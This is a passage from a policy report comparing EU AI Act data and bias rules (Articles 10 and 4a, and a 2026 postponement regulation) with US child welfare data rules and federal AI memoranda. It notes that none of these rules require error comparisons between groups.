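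| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Requires checks by group? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Starts in December 2027 for credit and benefits tools | Partly |
| EU AI Act, Article 4a | In force | No, but it permits the use of sensitive data for them |
| US child welfare information system rules | Apply to states that join the programme | No |
| US memorandum on government AI | Applies to federal agencies | Not explicitly |

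The European Commission's *Article 10*, the current text of the AI Act's main rule on data, applies to high-risk systems, including tools that score people for credit or assess their eligibility for public benefits. Developers must consider where the data came from, why they were collected, what they are supposed to measure, and which gaps prevent compliance with the Act. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to correct them.

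The data duties in Article 10 of the EU AI Act closely match the faults in administrative data, including poor indicators. The data must be sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. They must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups on which the system is meant to be used. But Article 10 doesn't prescribe error rates by group, a maximum gap between groups or a check against an outside source. A developer that examined only its own records could therefore miss events that those records omit more often for one group.

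Article 10 concerns the data that developers use to train and test a system. A well-tested model can still produce an inaccurate score for someone whose own file is incomplete. A separate article makes organisations that use a system responsible for the relevance of the data they enter, to the extent that they control that data.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for these uses until 2 December 2027. The rules will cover systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender could therefore keep using an older model indefinitely without meeting Article 10, as long as it didn't significantly change the design.

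The same regulation added Article 4a, which already applies. It lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Previously, the Act gave this permission only to developers of high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection bodies had recommended in January 2026 that such processing still be allowed only when strictly necessary and with robust safeguards.

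The safeguards address part of the surveillance objection. An organisation must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. It must also limit reuse of the data, withhold them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Outside auditors may therefore be unable to see the data, and the agency may have to collect them again for later checks. Those checks matter because a correction in Amsterdam worked on old records but failed on new applicants.

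US federal rules on child welfare data focus more on records than on models. Dwyer describes the Comprehensive Child Welfare Information System, an optional federal programme for states. States that join must protect data quality and exchange data with Medicaid, schools, courts and other agencies. The rules also require automated checks, a data quality plan and a review every two years. These measures can catch blank fields and late entries, but the rules don't require states to compare gaps between racial groups.

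Separate federal rules cover the foster care data that states report to the national government. They allow errors in up to 10% of records for each data item. A state could meet that standard even if the item were missing for every child in a group that made up 10% of the total.

The Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum in April 2025 on federal agencies' own use of AI. Before using AI for decisions with serious effects on people, an agency must test it and assess the quality of its data and its possible effects on civil rights. The agency must also monitor the system and give people a way to appeal. The 2024 memorandum it replaced explicitly required agencies to look for differences in performance between demographic groups. Neither memorandum covers a county that scores its own residents, so neither would have required Allegheny to compare the errors of its housing or child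 welfare tools by race.
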